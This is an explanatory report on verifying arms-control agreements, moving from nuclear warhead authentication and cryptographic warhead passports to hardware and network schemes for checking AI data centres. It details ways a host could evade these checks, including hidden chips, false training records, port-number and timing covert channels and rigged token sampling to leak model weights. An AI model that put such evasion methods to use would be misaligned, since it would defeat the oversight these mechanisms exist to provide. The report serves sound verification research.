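Since no real measurement is perfectly zero-knowledge, a host would want to know how much a particular method reveals. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose measuring this, for any technology, by how much closer the data bring the inspector's beliefs to the truth. The more usual measure is how much the inspector's uncertainty falls, but by that measure an inspector who becomes certain of a wrong value seems to have learned a great deal.

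Let *Θ* be the secret property and *X* the data the inspector sees. On average, he learns

*I*(*Θ*; *X*) + *D*(*p*(*X*) ‖ *p*₀(*X*)).

The first term, called natural learning, is the mutual information between the property and the data. It measures how closely the data follow differences between one warhead and another. The second term, corrective learning, measures how far the inspector's forecast of the data, *p*₀, was from their true distribution, *p*. An inspector who starts with worse information is more surprised by the data and learns more from them.

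In the preload example, both terms are zero. The total has the same distribution whatever the warhead lets through, so it carries no information about *Θ*. The inspector could also predict that distribution exactly, because the two sides agreed on the maximum. If the host used a fixed preload of 4,200, neither term would generally be zero.

Macdonald and Kemp tested their measure on 10,000 simulated warheads with up to 100 measurements each. Its correlation with the accuracy of the inspector's estimate was 0.88, compared with 0.45 for the usual measure. In another simulation, they added a secret random number to the data, and the inspector became steadily more confident of a value that was wrong by 9.5 on average, where the true average was 40. Unlike their measure, the usual one counted this growing confidence as learning.

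The host can calculate natural learning without knowing anything about the inspector. Macdonald and Kemp recommend it as a lower bound, but the bound can be a poor guide. If all warheads of a type were exactly alike, natural learning would be zero even for a method that showed the inspector the complete radiograph, because there would be no differences between warheads to learn about. Everything the inspector learned about the design would be corrective learning, which has no general upper limit and which the host can calculate only by guessing what the inspector already believes. The measure is therefore better for comparing methods under the same assumptions than for certifying that a method is safe.

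They also note that more transparent data improves soundness but weakens privacy. In 2018 they were still working on a similar measure for soundness, which a negotiator would need in order to decide how much secrecy to give up for certainty.

### A passport for each warhead

A measurement shows that an object is genuine on the day it is measured. A treaty that limited whole stockpiles would also need records of where each warhead is and what has happened to it, and those records are secret too. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose that each country keep a "warhead passport" for every weapon and prove that the entries comply with the treaty without revealing them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, published the idea in 2021 and showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

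The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The host takes an entry, such as a warhead's location, adds a random number, computes a hash of both and sends the hash to the other country. The hash does not reveal the location, but the host cannot later claim a different one, because the hashes would not match. Without the random number, the other country could hash every possible location, since there are few, and see which one matched.

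Whenever the host moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry with the time, place, status, operation and staff involved. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The host sends the commitment with a short digital zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. One rule might require a journey between two sites to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed the train beyond that, the host could not produce the proof and would have to declare an exception and explain it. The other side could accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

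At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to open particular fields of particular entries. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia asks about an entry and learns that it recorded maintenance at Pantex in Texas. Because the United States also opens the link to the previous entry, Russia can infer that the same warhead was already at Pantex and inactive at that time. Such inferences help a challenger check the other side's account, but they also reveal more than the opened fields contain. The hosts in the British and Norwegian exercise similarly found that harmless answers became sensitive when combined.

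Perry and Zhukov wrote a working version with rules based on advice from retired American officials who had worked on the two countries' warhead inventory systems. On a rented cloud computer, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 25 milliseconds to check. They estimate that 10,000 entries a day for 30 years would need only about 22 gigabytes of storage. Preparing the proofs at that rate would require about 260 such computers running all the time across the two countries.

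Neither country trusts the other's hash functions, so each commitment contains two hashes of the same entry, one by an American standard and one by a Russian standard. Perry and Zhukov say that a weakness in one function would not affect the overall security, which is true for the inspector because a host substituting a false entry would have to find one that matched both hashes. The host has less protection because the other country receives both hashes, and a flaw that let it work back from either one to the entry would expose the secret.

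The proofs also depend on public parameters generated at the start. Anyone who kept the random numbers used to make these parameters could prove false statements, so the two countries would have to generate the parameters together in a way that left neither with all the random numbers.

A valid proof shows that the records obey the rules, but the records may still be false. Perry and Zhukov would take the data from the inventory systems the two countries already use. They argue that a government would not risk keeping a false second set of records, because it could lose track of its own weapons and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. This argument is persuasive for warheads that move and need regular maintenance, but weaker for a few warheads that a government never entered in the system and kept in one place. Those warheads would generate no entries or commitments for the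 other country to challenge. A dummy could also have a passport that obeyed every rule. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system can only complement inspections, in which someone still has to measure the object.

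## Jointly vetted devices for checking AI data centres

A warhead's passport refers to a physical object that an inspector can measure, but an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer produced by running a program on data. In principle, a developer could prove mathematically that it had trained a model as it claimed, without an inspector entering the building. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes such proofs as "egregiously expensive" for AI. Several groups have therefore proposed devices in or near the data centre, which the host and the inspector would both have to trust, as they do the equipment in warhead inspections.

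### What a state would have to prove

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will widely deploy a powerful model until tests have shown how far it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Each would want to know which models the other had trained, how much computation it had used, and what the tests had found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how a state could prove these facts. The working paper, written for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 interviews with specialists and had not yet gone through formal peer review. It covers only large-scale work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

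In their scheme the host first declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it did with them. The inspector then has four things to establish:

- The host did the work it declared, so the declared model really came from the declared code and data.
- The model, data and code meet the agreed rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The host has no hidden chips that could do one.

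A host that wants to cheat will target whichever of the four checks is easiest to get past, so the scheme is about as reliable as that check.

Inspectors can measure the neutrons and gamma rays that a warhead gives off. A data centre gives off heat and draws power, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. They would need information about the weights, the data and the code. The host cannot hand these over, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the data and code can be used to make another.

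In one respect, a model's weights are easier to protect than a warhead's secrets. The mass of a plutonium core is one number, and a few leaked bits would narrow it down. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so a device leaking a million bits a day would need about 22,000 years to leak them all. But a description of a new training method might fill only a page or two, and the same device could leak it in less than a day. A limit on how much information leaves a device therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the training methods.

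### Which nuclear comparisons carry over

Researchers had compared AI agreements with nuclear arms control before RAND's paper. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 paper by Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of RAND's paper. He argued that checking AI might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if states concentrate on chips and prepare the methods and institutions early. The review also reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues see in comparing chips with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them.

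In an AI agreement, the host would be a company, or a government answering for its companies. The inspector could be a rival government or an international body. Baker and colleagues call the host the Prover and the inspector the Verifier, and adapted their four checks from a framework the IAEA uses. The table lists the main comparisons. Those marked "inference" are inferred from the warhead cases, not taken from the papers on AI.

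| Warhead inspection | AI data centre | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on uranium and plutonium | Controls on high-end AI chips | Sastry and colleagues, with reservations |
| Host's staff escort the inspectors | Host's staff escort the inspectors | Baker and colleagues |
| IAEA checks a plant's design for hidden rooms | Inspectors check a data centre for hidden rooms | Baker and colleagues |
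| Warhead's secret design | Weights, data and code | inference |
| Information barrier | Processor or small cluster that sees the secrets and reports only a result | inference |
| Green or red lamp | "Pass" or "fail" on an agreed rule | inference |

### Security features inside the chip

AI chips already have some features that an agreement could rely on. Secure boot prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature, and a private key inside the chip lets that software sign messages. A chip could use these features to issue a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a certain program and data set had produced a certain model. The inspector would check the certificate's signature without seeing the model's weights.

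A feature called Confidential Computing could handle the tests. The host supplies its encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions. The hardware gives access only to a program that both sides have read in advance, and the output is a signed result. The host can check that the program reports very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". The inspector keeps the questions secret because a host that knew them could prepare its model to pass. Both sides therefore have secrets to protect, whereas a warhead inspector has little to hide except his random choices.

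A host could still hide a job by deleting its certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. The inspector would include a fresh random number when requesting the count, so that the host could not replay an old answer. A host might also hide a forbidden model inside innocent-looking data. Finding it would require software that can recognise weights however the host has stored them, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems.

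The chip's designer and manufacturer build these features, and the host owns the chip and keeps it in its own building, so the inspector has to rely on a device it neither made nor controls. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such protected environments are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor. Under an agreement between the United States and China, one side might well have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies.

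A chip feature that one state wants for verification may look like a backdoor to the state that buys the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or extract data from it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for sale to China. The agency referred to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists location tracking and remote disablement among the mechanisms that could support an agreement on chips.

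Such features also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's protected computing technologies during 2024. Faults in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues conclude that unless states make a major effort, features inside the chip will probably have permanent flaws that a determined host can exploit.

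An AI chip that has processed weights should be easier to release for examination than an instrument that has measured a warhead. The chip keeps the weights in working memory, which loses its contents without power, as the AVNG's memory did. The host would still have to rule out hidden permanent storage, so it would probably prefer the inspector to take samples before the chips went into service.

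### A processor that watches the chip

Another design uses a separate processor to do the checking for the inspector. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed an early version, a "compliance processor" that every instruction would have to pass through before reaching the main chip. Later versions call it a guarantee processor, and the whole arrangement a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The guarantee processor sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, monitors the instructions and data going in and out, and reports agreed facts, such as how many calculations the chip has done or which data it used. It could also block work that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

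*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that rival powers would ideally let a trusted third party inspect everything and report only the conclusions. Since they are unlikely to agree on one, the guarantee processor would take its place. It does the same job as an information barrier, but for as long as the chip is in use, whereas a warhead barrier works for a few minutes.

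The two sides would have to accept one design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British research funding agency, describe three ways to agree on one. One is for states to examine an existing design, preferably an open-source one such as the OpenTitan security chip. Examination might miss a subtle weakness, though, and Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Another way is for states to develop a new design together and make every participant justify each choice, which resembles the joint design that the British and Norwegians recommended.

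If the blocs cannot cooperate even that far, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then falsify a report alone. This improves on the arrangement Simmons proposed for seismic stations, because extra bits hidden in one processor's output would cause a mismatch. But both processors would have access to the weights, and either might leak them by another route, such as radio signals. A bloc could also disable the other's chips by making its own processor's output differ. Both blocs would still need to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

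Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring the factory too, with cameras and representatives of each bloc on site. They also propose tests by someone other than the manufacturer and random assignment of finished chips to test sites and customers. About one finished device in a thousand would be tested extensively, and examiners would image at least some of these in detail.

A random sample of that size has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered devices. If only one sampled device in ten went on to detailed imaging, and only imaging could reveal the alteration, the chance of finding one would fall to about 10 per cent. Random sampling protects the inspector, who fears a large secret training run, better than it protects the host, who fears a single leak. Training a large model in secret would take many altered devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model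 might take only one. A single altered device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled.

Once in use, each device would stay on a register, and inspectors would visit data centres at random to look for signs of tampering. The devices could also log when they were off, so the host would have to explain any gap long enough for someone to alter them. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, which would protect the host's secrets and prevent the host from repairing an opened device and quietly returning it to use. But nobody could study a suspicious failure for long unless both sides did so together before the device was destroyed.

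Ansari sees a weakness in putting all these functions in one processor, since a single successful attack would defeat them all. He also notes that nobody has worked out how much the processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

### Network taps and power meters

The RAND paper also describes separate devices that watch the chips from outside. These can be simple, built for security and added to existing data centres. The devices must be trustworthy, but the host's own chips no longer have to be. Baker and colleagues think this avoids the worst security problems of features inside the chip, but expect that a host could get round either approach until research has made substantial progress.

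A network tap copies data passing between chips or servers. The traffic between individual chips would reveal the most, but it runs over proprietary connections at terabytes per second, and tapping it would require redesigning that hardware. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second, which is easier to tap but shows less. A complete recording of that traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep a random sample. A sample of one part in a thousand would still come to over eight terabytes a day for each tap.

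The inspector's software would then have to establish that the cluster had run the declared program and nothing else. It could predict the traffic from the program and compare the prediction with the sample, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, but they describe a partial test that does not depend on solving it. The tap sends the cluster enough random data to fill its memory and then requests the data back. If the cluster returns all of it, its memory had no room for an undeclared model at that moment.

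Encrypting the chips' traffic complicates the tap, because the host then has to share a key with the inspector's equipment. Baker and colleagues would confine that key to chips the host supervises. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the tap to the data centre's outside connection and tries to avoid relying on a processor both sides trust.

The other kind of device is an analogue sensor, which measures power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions and does not read the weights as data. The inspector would use the readings for compute accounting, estimating the total work the chips did and subtracting the declared work to see what remains. Undeclared work would make the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, or make the chips use more power than those jobs require.

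In a data centre of 10,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide the work of 500 chips. With 100,000 chips, it could hide the work of 5,000, which is a large-scale project by RAND's definition. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside devices suit situations in which a small undeclared share would do little harm. That share becomes more dangerous over time, since AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Ansari adds that nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. A host could also hide undeclared work by understating how fast its chips are, so the inspector has to check the chips' specifications as well.

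Both sides would vet the taps and sensors in advance. Baker and colleagues want identical, simple and preferably open-source designs for all parties. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and watch their manufacture, and could keep them disconnected from the internet. The inspector would buy parts from suppliers he trusts, seal the devices and open some of the seals at random for checks. Baker and colleagues do not claim that this would be easy.

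The host might let a sensor that recorded only power use leave the data centre afterwards. But a tap's samples can contain pieces of the weights, so the host would have the same reason to keep a used tap as an instrument that had measured a warhead. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would use off-the-shelf parts and follow a strict rule that confidential data never leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form. The system relies on guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring, and does not require anyone to examine the chips in depth.

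*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check that does not involve reading the data. A data centre would be divided into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join others to train a large model, which requires the chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the site, but not see the code. This is like sealing the exits of a dismantlement room instead of measuring the warhead inside. The check is less effective against training methods that need little communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

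### Small clusters that repeat the work

Sensors can show how much work the chips did but not what the work was. To check that, several proposals rely on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that repeats random parts of the declared work.

During training, the host saves snapshots of the weights at intervals and records which data it used and in what order. The inspector picks an interval at random. The trusted cluster loads the snapshot from the start of the interval, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result roughly matches the snapshot from the end. The match is only approximate because AI chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation. The inspector can test other intervals too, and the checks repeat only a fraction of the original computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that this evidence is statistical,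 not a cryptographic proof.

A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but a host that has not done the work might construct a false record that also passes. The inspector therefore needs further tests that such a record would fail. Baker and colleagues list candidates but say it is unclear which would be enough. The margin allowed for approximate results makes false records harder to rule out, since they need to be only approximately right.

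The inspector supplies, physically secures and runs the cluster's computers, so he does not have to rely on the host's machines. The host controls the room and every connection out of it. It can shield the room against radio signals, supervise the operators, watch what the screens show, and search people for storage devices when they leave. Torland took similar precautions in the British and Norwegian exercise, but there it also supplied the instruments. Here the host can accept the inspector's computers because they cannot send anything out without passing through the host.

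The equipment may have to stay in that room for as long as it could hold secrets. Baker and colleagues allow mainly a small, agreed amount of information about compliance to leave the cluster. Inspectors who wanted to take their computers home would presumably have to let the host erase or destroy the storage first.

How much information the inspector needs depends on who does the testing. A fixed program can report a single yes or no, but its programmers have to anticipate every trick. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but in doing so they learn some of the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since the two sides could wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards, though they are unsure when such systems will be reliable enough.

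The trusted cluster might also have to use the host's type of chip, because code written for one chip may behave differently on another. Any backdoor in that type of chip would then be in the cluster too. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host convert its code for chips the inspector trusts, or that the inspector simulate the host's chip in software. One specialist told them that simulation takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so the inspector could use it only for very small tests.

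### Taking a chip apart

Even verification devices that sit outside the AI chips contain chips. An appendix to the RAND paper describes how an inspector might check all the hardware and software in such a device. For each part, someone has to disclose the design, show that the finished part matches it, search the design for weaknesses and deal with any they find.

To match a chip to its design, examiners first remove its layers one at a time ("delayering"), photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout the designer has disclosed. This shows only whether the factory followed the layout. Examiners then have to show that the layout corresponds to the circuit the designer claims to have drawn, either by tracing the circuit from the pictures or by running the design software again. Rerunning the software can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may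 not give exactly the same layout twice. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with the designer's description as an open problem.

A chip that perfectly matches its disclosed design could still contain a backdoor that the designer put there. Much research on hardware security assumes that the factory may cheat but the designer is honest. In an agreement between rivals, the designer may cheat too, so the examiners also have to search the design for backdoors. The RAND proposal would require the designer to disclose the chip's layout, which companies would resist because it is a valuable trade secret.

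A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, and scanning them one after another could take too long for an inspection. Baker and colleagues propose grinding each of many copies of the chip down to a different layer, so that examiners can photograph all the layers at once. At 30,000 dollars a chip, 100 copies would cost 3 million dollars, and the examiners would need several such sets to remove errors from the pictures. The method also assumes that the copies are alike. If the host had altered one layer in one chip out of 100, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that the altered chip was the one ground down to that layer. The method would work well against a backdoor in every chip, which Ansari considers the most serious threat from states, but badly if only a few chips were altered.

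Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502 in the Apple IIe, but the inspector may need to scan only the part that carries out the security functions. Ansari describes a proposed security circuit with fewer than 40,000 transistors, about as many as nine or ten 6502s, although he doubts that such a small circuit could also resist physical attacks. The inspector would then have to show that the small circuit really controls the rest of the chip, because the designer could otherwise supply a flawless security module as a decoy.

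Software needs similar vetting. Secure boot relies on firmware, the software stored in the chip, to confirm that the system is genuine, but altered firmware could falsely report that it is genuine. Tolk found the same problem with a warhead instrument that displays its own hash. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the memory that holds the first piece of firmware. For the layers above it, they think a program that isolates jobs from one another might be small enough to vet, with tens of thousands of lines of code compared with millions in a general operating system.

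### Six layers, three of them people

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers of verification and intend each to work without the others:

| Layer | What the inspector relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | Signed records of each job | Untrusted makers, flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic between chips | Interpreting the traffic, redesigning connections |
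| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings, plus repeated work | Margin of error, false records |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Well-prepared liars |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Hard for third parties to check |

The layers that rely on people need no new technology, so states could start with them. They also make it harder to cheat on the other layers. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told the RAND team that many people in a company would normally know of a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini.

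Under a formal programme, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person, so a company could not easily keep a worried employee away from the inspectors. A state could respond by giving the secret work to a small, closely watched group. AI systems that write code may also reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

Adding layers helps as long as they fail for different reasons. In the RAND design, taps and analogue sensors would both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, so a host that corrupted those clusters could defeat two layers at once. Staff reports and intelligence do not depend on the clusters, so they are more valuable than their uncertain reliability would suggest.

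Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector respond in escalating steps when the layers disagree. The inspector would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular point, then demand more intrusive checks there, and finally call for a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. This gives an honest host several chances to explain a fault before anyone accuses it of cheating, though a dishonest host could use them to gain time.

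### How much of this exists

Companies sell chips with Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an American AI company, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The participants were cooperating, as Norway and Britain were, so the pilot could not show whether the method would work against a host determined to cheat.

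The devices meant for rival states are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and classed flexHEG reports, proofs of training and counters inside the chip as technically plausible but without a working prototype. One estimate he cites is that mechanisms inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart had been more hopeful about a version of flexHEG that could be added to existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in research grants for flexHEG in 2024, which is small compared with the cost of the chips it would guard.

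Ansari argues that verification hardware does not have to be impossible to break. A state with a specialised laboratory can open and alter a chip, but it cannot do this economically to thousands of them, and he thinks it is enough for an attack to leave evidence that an inspector can find. The IAEA applies the same standard to its seals. This standard suits an inspector who needs to detect a large violation, but it does little for a host whose model weights have been stolen, because evidence of the theft does not undo it.

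Until better devices exist, states could let inspectors into data centres instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could begin by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now. A state that admitted inspectors would have to trust its escorts and its searches at the door, as Torland did. The inspectors would know where the chips were but not what they were computing.

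## Recording an AI data centre's traffic without a processor both sides trust

The devices that could show an inspector what a data centre is computing contain their own chips, which both sides would have to vet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper by Naci Cankaya and four colleagues, assumes that rival states will not agree on a chip they both trust. It cites a survey of ways to check chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The paper proposes that each side use its own processors and watch the other's through simple pieces of glass.

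The system records everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The host could still run an undeclared job but should not be able to send the results out unnoticed, and most large jobs are of little use if their results stay in the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for data centres that answer users' requests, not for those that train models.

### Committing to data without showing them

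As with the warhead passports, the inspector receives only a hash of the data, in this case 256 bits long however much data it covers. The host can keep the data secret for a year, but if it then has to produce the data, only the original will match the hash.

The traffic hashes lack the random number that protects the passport entries from guessing. A chatbot often sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with about 200 bytes of standard formatting around each. If each hash covered one token and the formatting were predictable, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, with the formatting included, and read the answer by matching the recorded hashes against that list.

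Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. That is enough to hash every sequence of three tokens, or every sequence of six if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing 100 packets together.

### From the cable to the checking facility

An audit would run as follows:

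1. A user's request arrives encrypted. The host decrypts it and passes it through a Secure Gateway Device, which stands between the decryption point and the AI servers.
2. The device removes hidden signals, and a processor that the inspector relies on hashes the contents, one agreed group of packets at a time.
3. The hashes travel to the inspector along their own optical fibre. The answer to the user passes through the same device on its way out.
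4. The host stores the full traffic for as long as the agreement requires.
5. The inspector later picks some hashes and demands the data behind them. The host sends the data to a separate closed facility, which does not show them to the inspector.
6. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded requests and checks that the answers give the same hashes.

The inspector's hash processor sees all the traffic unencrypted, so the host needs to know that it sends out only hashes. A passive optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends. In the simplest kind of splitter, the glass cores of two fibres are fused so that light entering one divides between both. This splitter has no electronics that could contain a hidden switch, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. It also stores nothing, so the inspector could presumably take a used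 one home, unlike an instrument that has measured a warhead.

The host hashes the same traffic itself and compares its hashes with those from the inspector's processor. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, so the processor cannot hide a message in a hash without causing a mismatch. The host also passes the hashes through its own re-timing device, so that the processor cannot signal by sending them early or late. A second splitter lets the inspector confirm that the host has not changed the hashes.

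Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two requests produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so a host challenged on that hash has to submit both requests.

The number of challenges the inspector needs does not depend on the size of the data centre. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. But a job that sends nothing out leaves no record. To find such a job, the inspector would have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. This is the compute accounting in the RAND proposal, and it has the same problem with margins of error.

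### Signals that a hash does not record

A hash covers the contents of a message, but the host can also signal in other ways. It could send packets slightly early or late, or vary the phase of the light when the receiver reads only its brightness. It could also use the packet's header, which carries addresses and other technical details, because network rules let the sender choose some fields, such as the port number that labels a connection. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a client uses port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections a second, it could send about 10 megabytes a day.

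The facility could not find such signals afterwards. It can repeat the model's calculation, but the calculation does not determine port numbers or the pauses between packets, so the facility has no correct values to compare them with. The gateway therefore has to remove the signals as the traffic passes.

An Active Warden does this. Cankaya and colleagues trace the idea to Simmons's prisoners' problem, in which a warden reads the prisoners' letters. An active warden also rewrites them. The device turns the incoming light into an electrical signal and emits new light, which removes variations in phase. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It sets unused bits to zero, replaces port numbers and similar fields with random values, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection.

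### Random numbers that neither side controls

The warden cannot use predictable values for every field, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack a connection. But whoever supplies the random values could choose them to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol:

1. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. When both have received the commitments, they reveal the numbers and check them against the commitments.
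3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree.

If the host's number is 1010 and the inspector's is 0110, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as one side picks its number at random, and neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare long lists of results in advance and use them in order, so both sides know which value comes next and can watch the warden's output through splitters to confirm that it used that value. A device could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing a result unfavourable to its side, so the two sides would presumably have to count refusals.

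### What it would cost and what would still leak

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, they estimate that the host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, assuming the most wasteful format. The hard drives for this would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

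In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note updated in April 2026, Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost. Taps on the much faster links inside would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

The table shows the worst-case leaks that the paper's figures imply for three remaining channels.

| How the host could signal | Possible leak | Proposed remedy |
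|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a model's possible answers | 40 million bits a second | Exactly repeatable calculations, or added noise |
| Varying the number of packets in each hundredth of a second | 1,900 bits a second on a 100-gigabit link | A fixed number of packets for each connection |
| Faking hardware failures | 1,000 bits a day | Monitoring the failure rate |

The first channel exists because a language model usually draws each token at random from several likely ones, and the host could rig the draw. The facility can repeat the draw with the same random numbers, which removes most of the host's freedom to do so. But AI chips round numbers slightly differently under different conditions, so the check has to tolerate small deviations. That leaves the host about a tenth of a bit per token for hidden data. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the host could leak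 a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Exactly repeatable calculation would close this channel for the same reason that signatures with only one valid form would have closed the one in the silo scheme. Cankaya and colleagues think such calculation is becoming practical, and note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published fully repeatable code for one of its large models.

They state other limits too. The scheme assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the building, so guards and sensors have to rule out signals sent by radio or through power lines. It does not limit what the host can send in, since users' requests can contain anything. It also cannot rule out a secret job whose result fits in a few bits.

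The gateway remains a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it at about 39 megabits a second, about 2,600 times slower than one 100-gigabit connection. Other researchers have built wardens that run at full speed, but those assume that one party trusts the device. In June 2026 Cankaya still listed a hardware warden among the engineering problems ready for someone to start on, and no report of a working gateway seems to have followed.

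### The discussion on LessWrong

In August 2026 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, presented the idea to a wider audience. *If you can't trust then verify* calls it the "Glass Perimeter" and says it is still in early development. It adds that a neutral third party's computer could settle disputed audits. It also cites the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Those inspectors were looking for a large object of a known type, so their success is weak evidence that a secret calculation could be checked.

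In this version, the inspector's computer may send out a counter, a hash and a signature. The post reasons that the host can see all three and so knows that no secrets are leaving, but this holds only for the counter and the hash, which the host can compute itself. The host can't compute the signature because it lacks the inspector's signing key. If the signature scheme involves a random choice, the signature can carry hidden bits, as Simmons found. At one signature a second with 200 hidden bits in each, the computer could send out a two-page description of a training method, about 32,000 bits, in under three minutes. To prevent this, the inspector would need to use a scheme with only one valid signature for each message.

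The post also gives a rule for audits. If *n* random checks find no violation, the inspector can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. Ten thousand clean checks would put the limit at 0.03 per cent, or the work of about 60 chips in a data centre of 200,000. The author concludes that cheating would be almost impossible to hide. But the rule assumes that each check detects any violation in the traffic it covers, which critics had already questioned.

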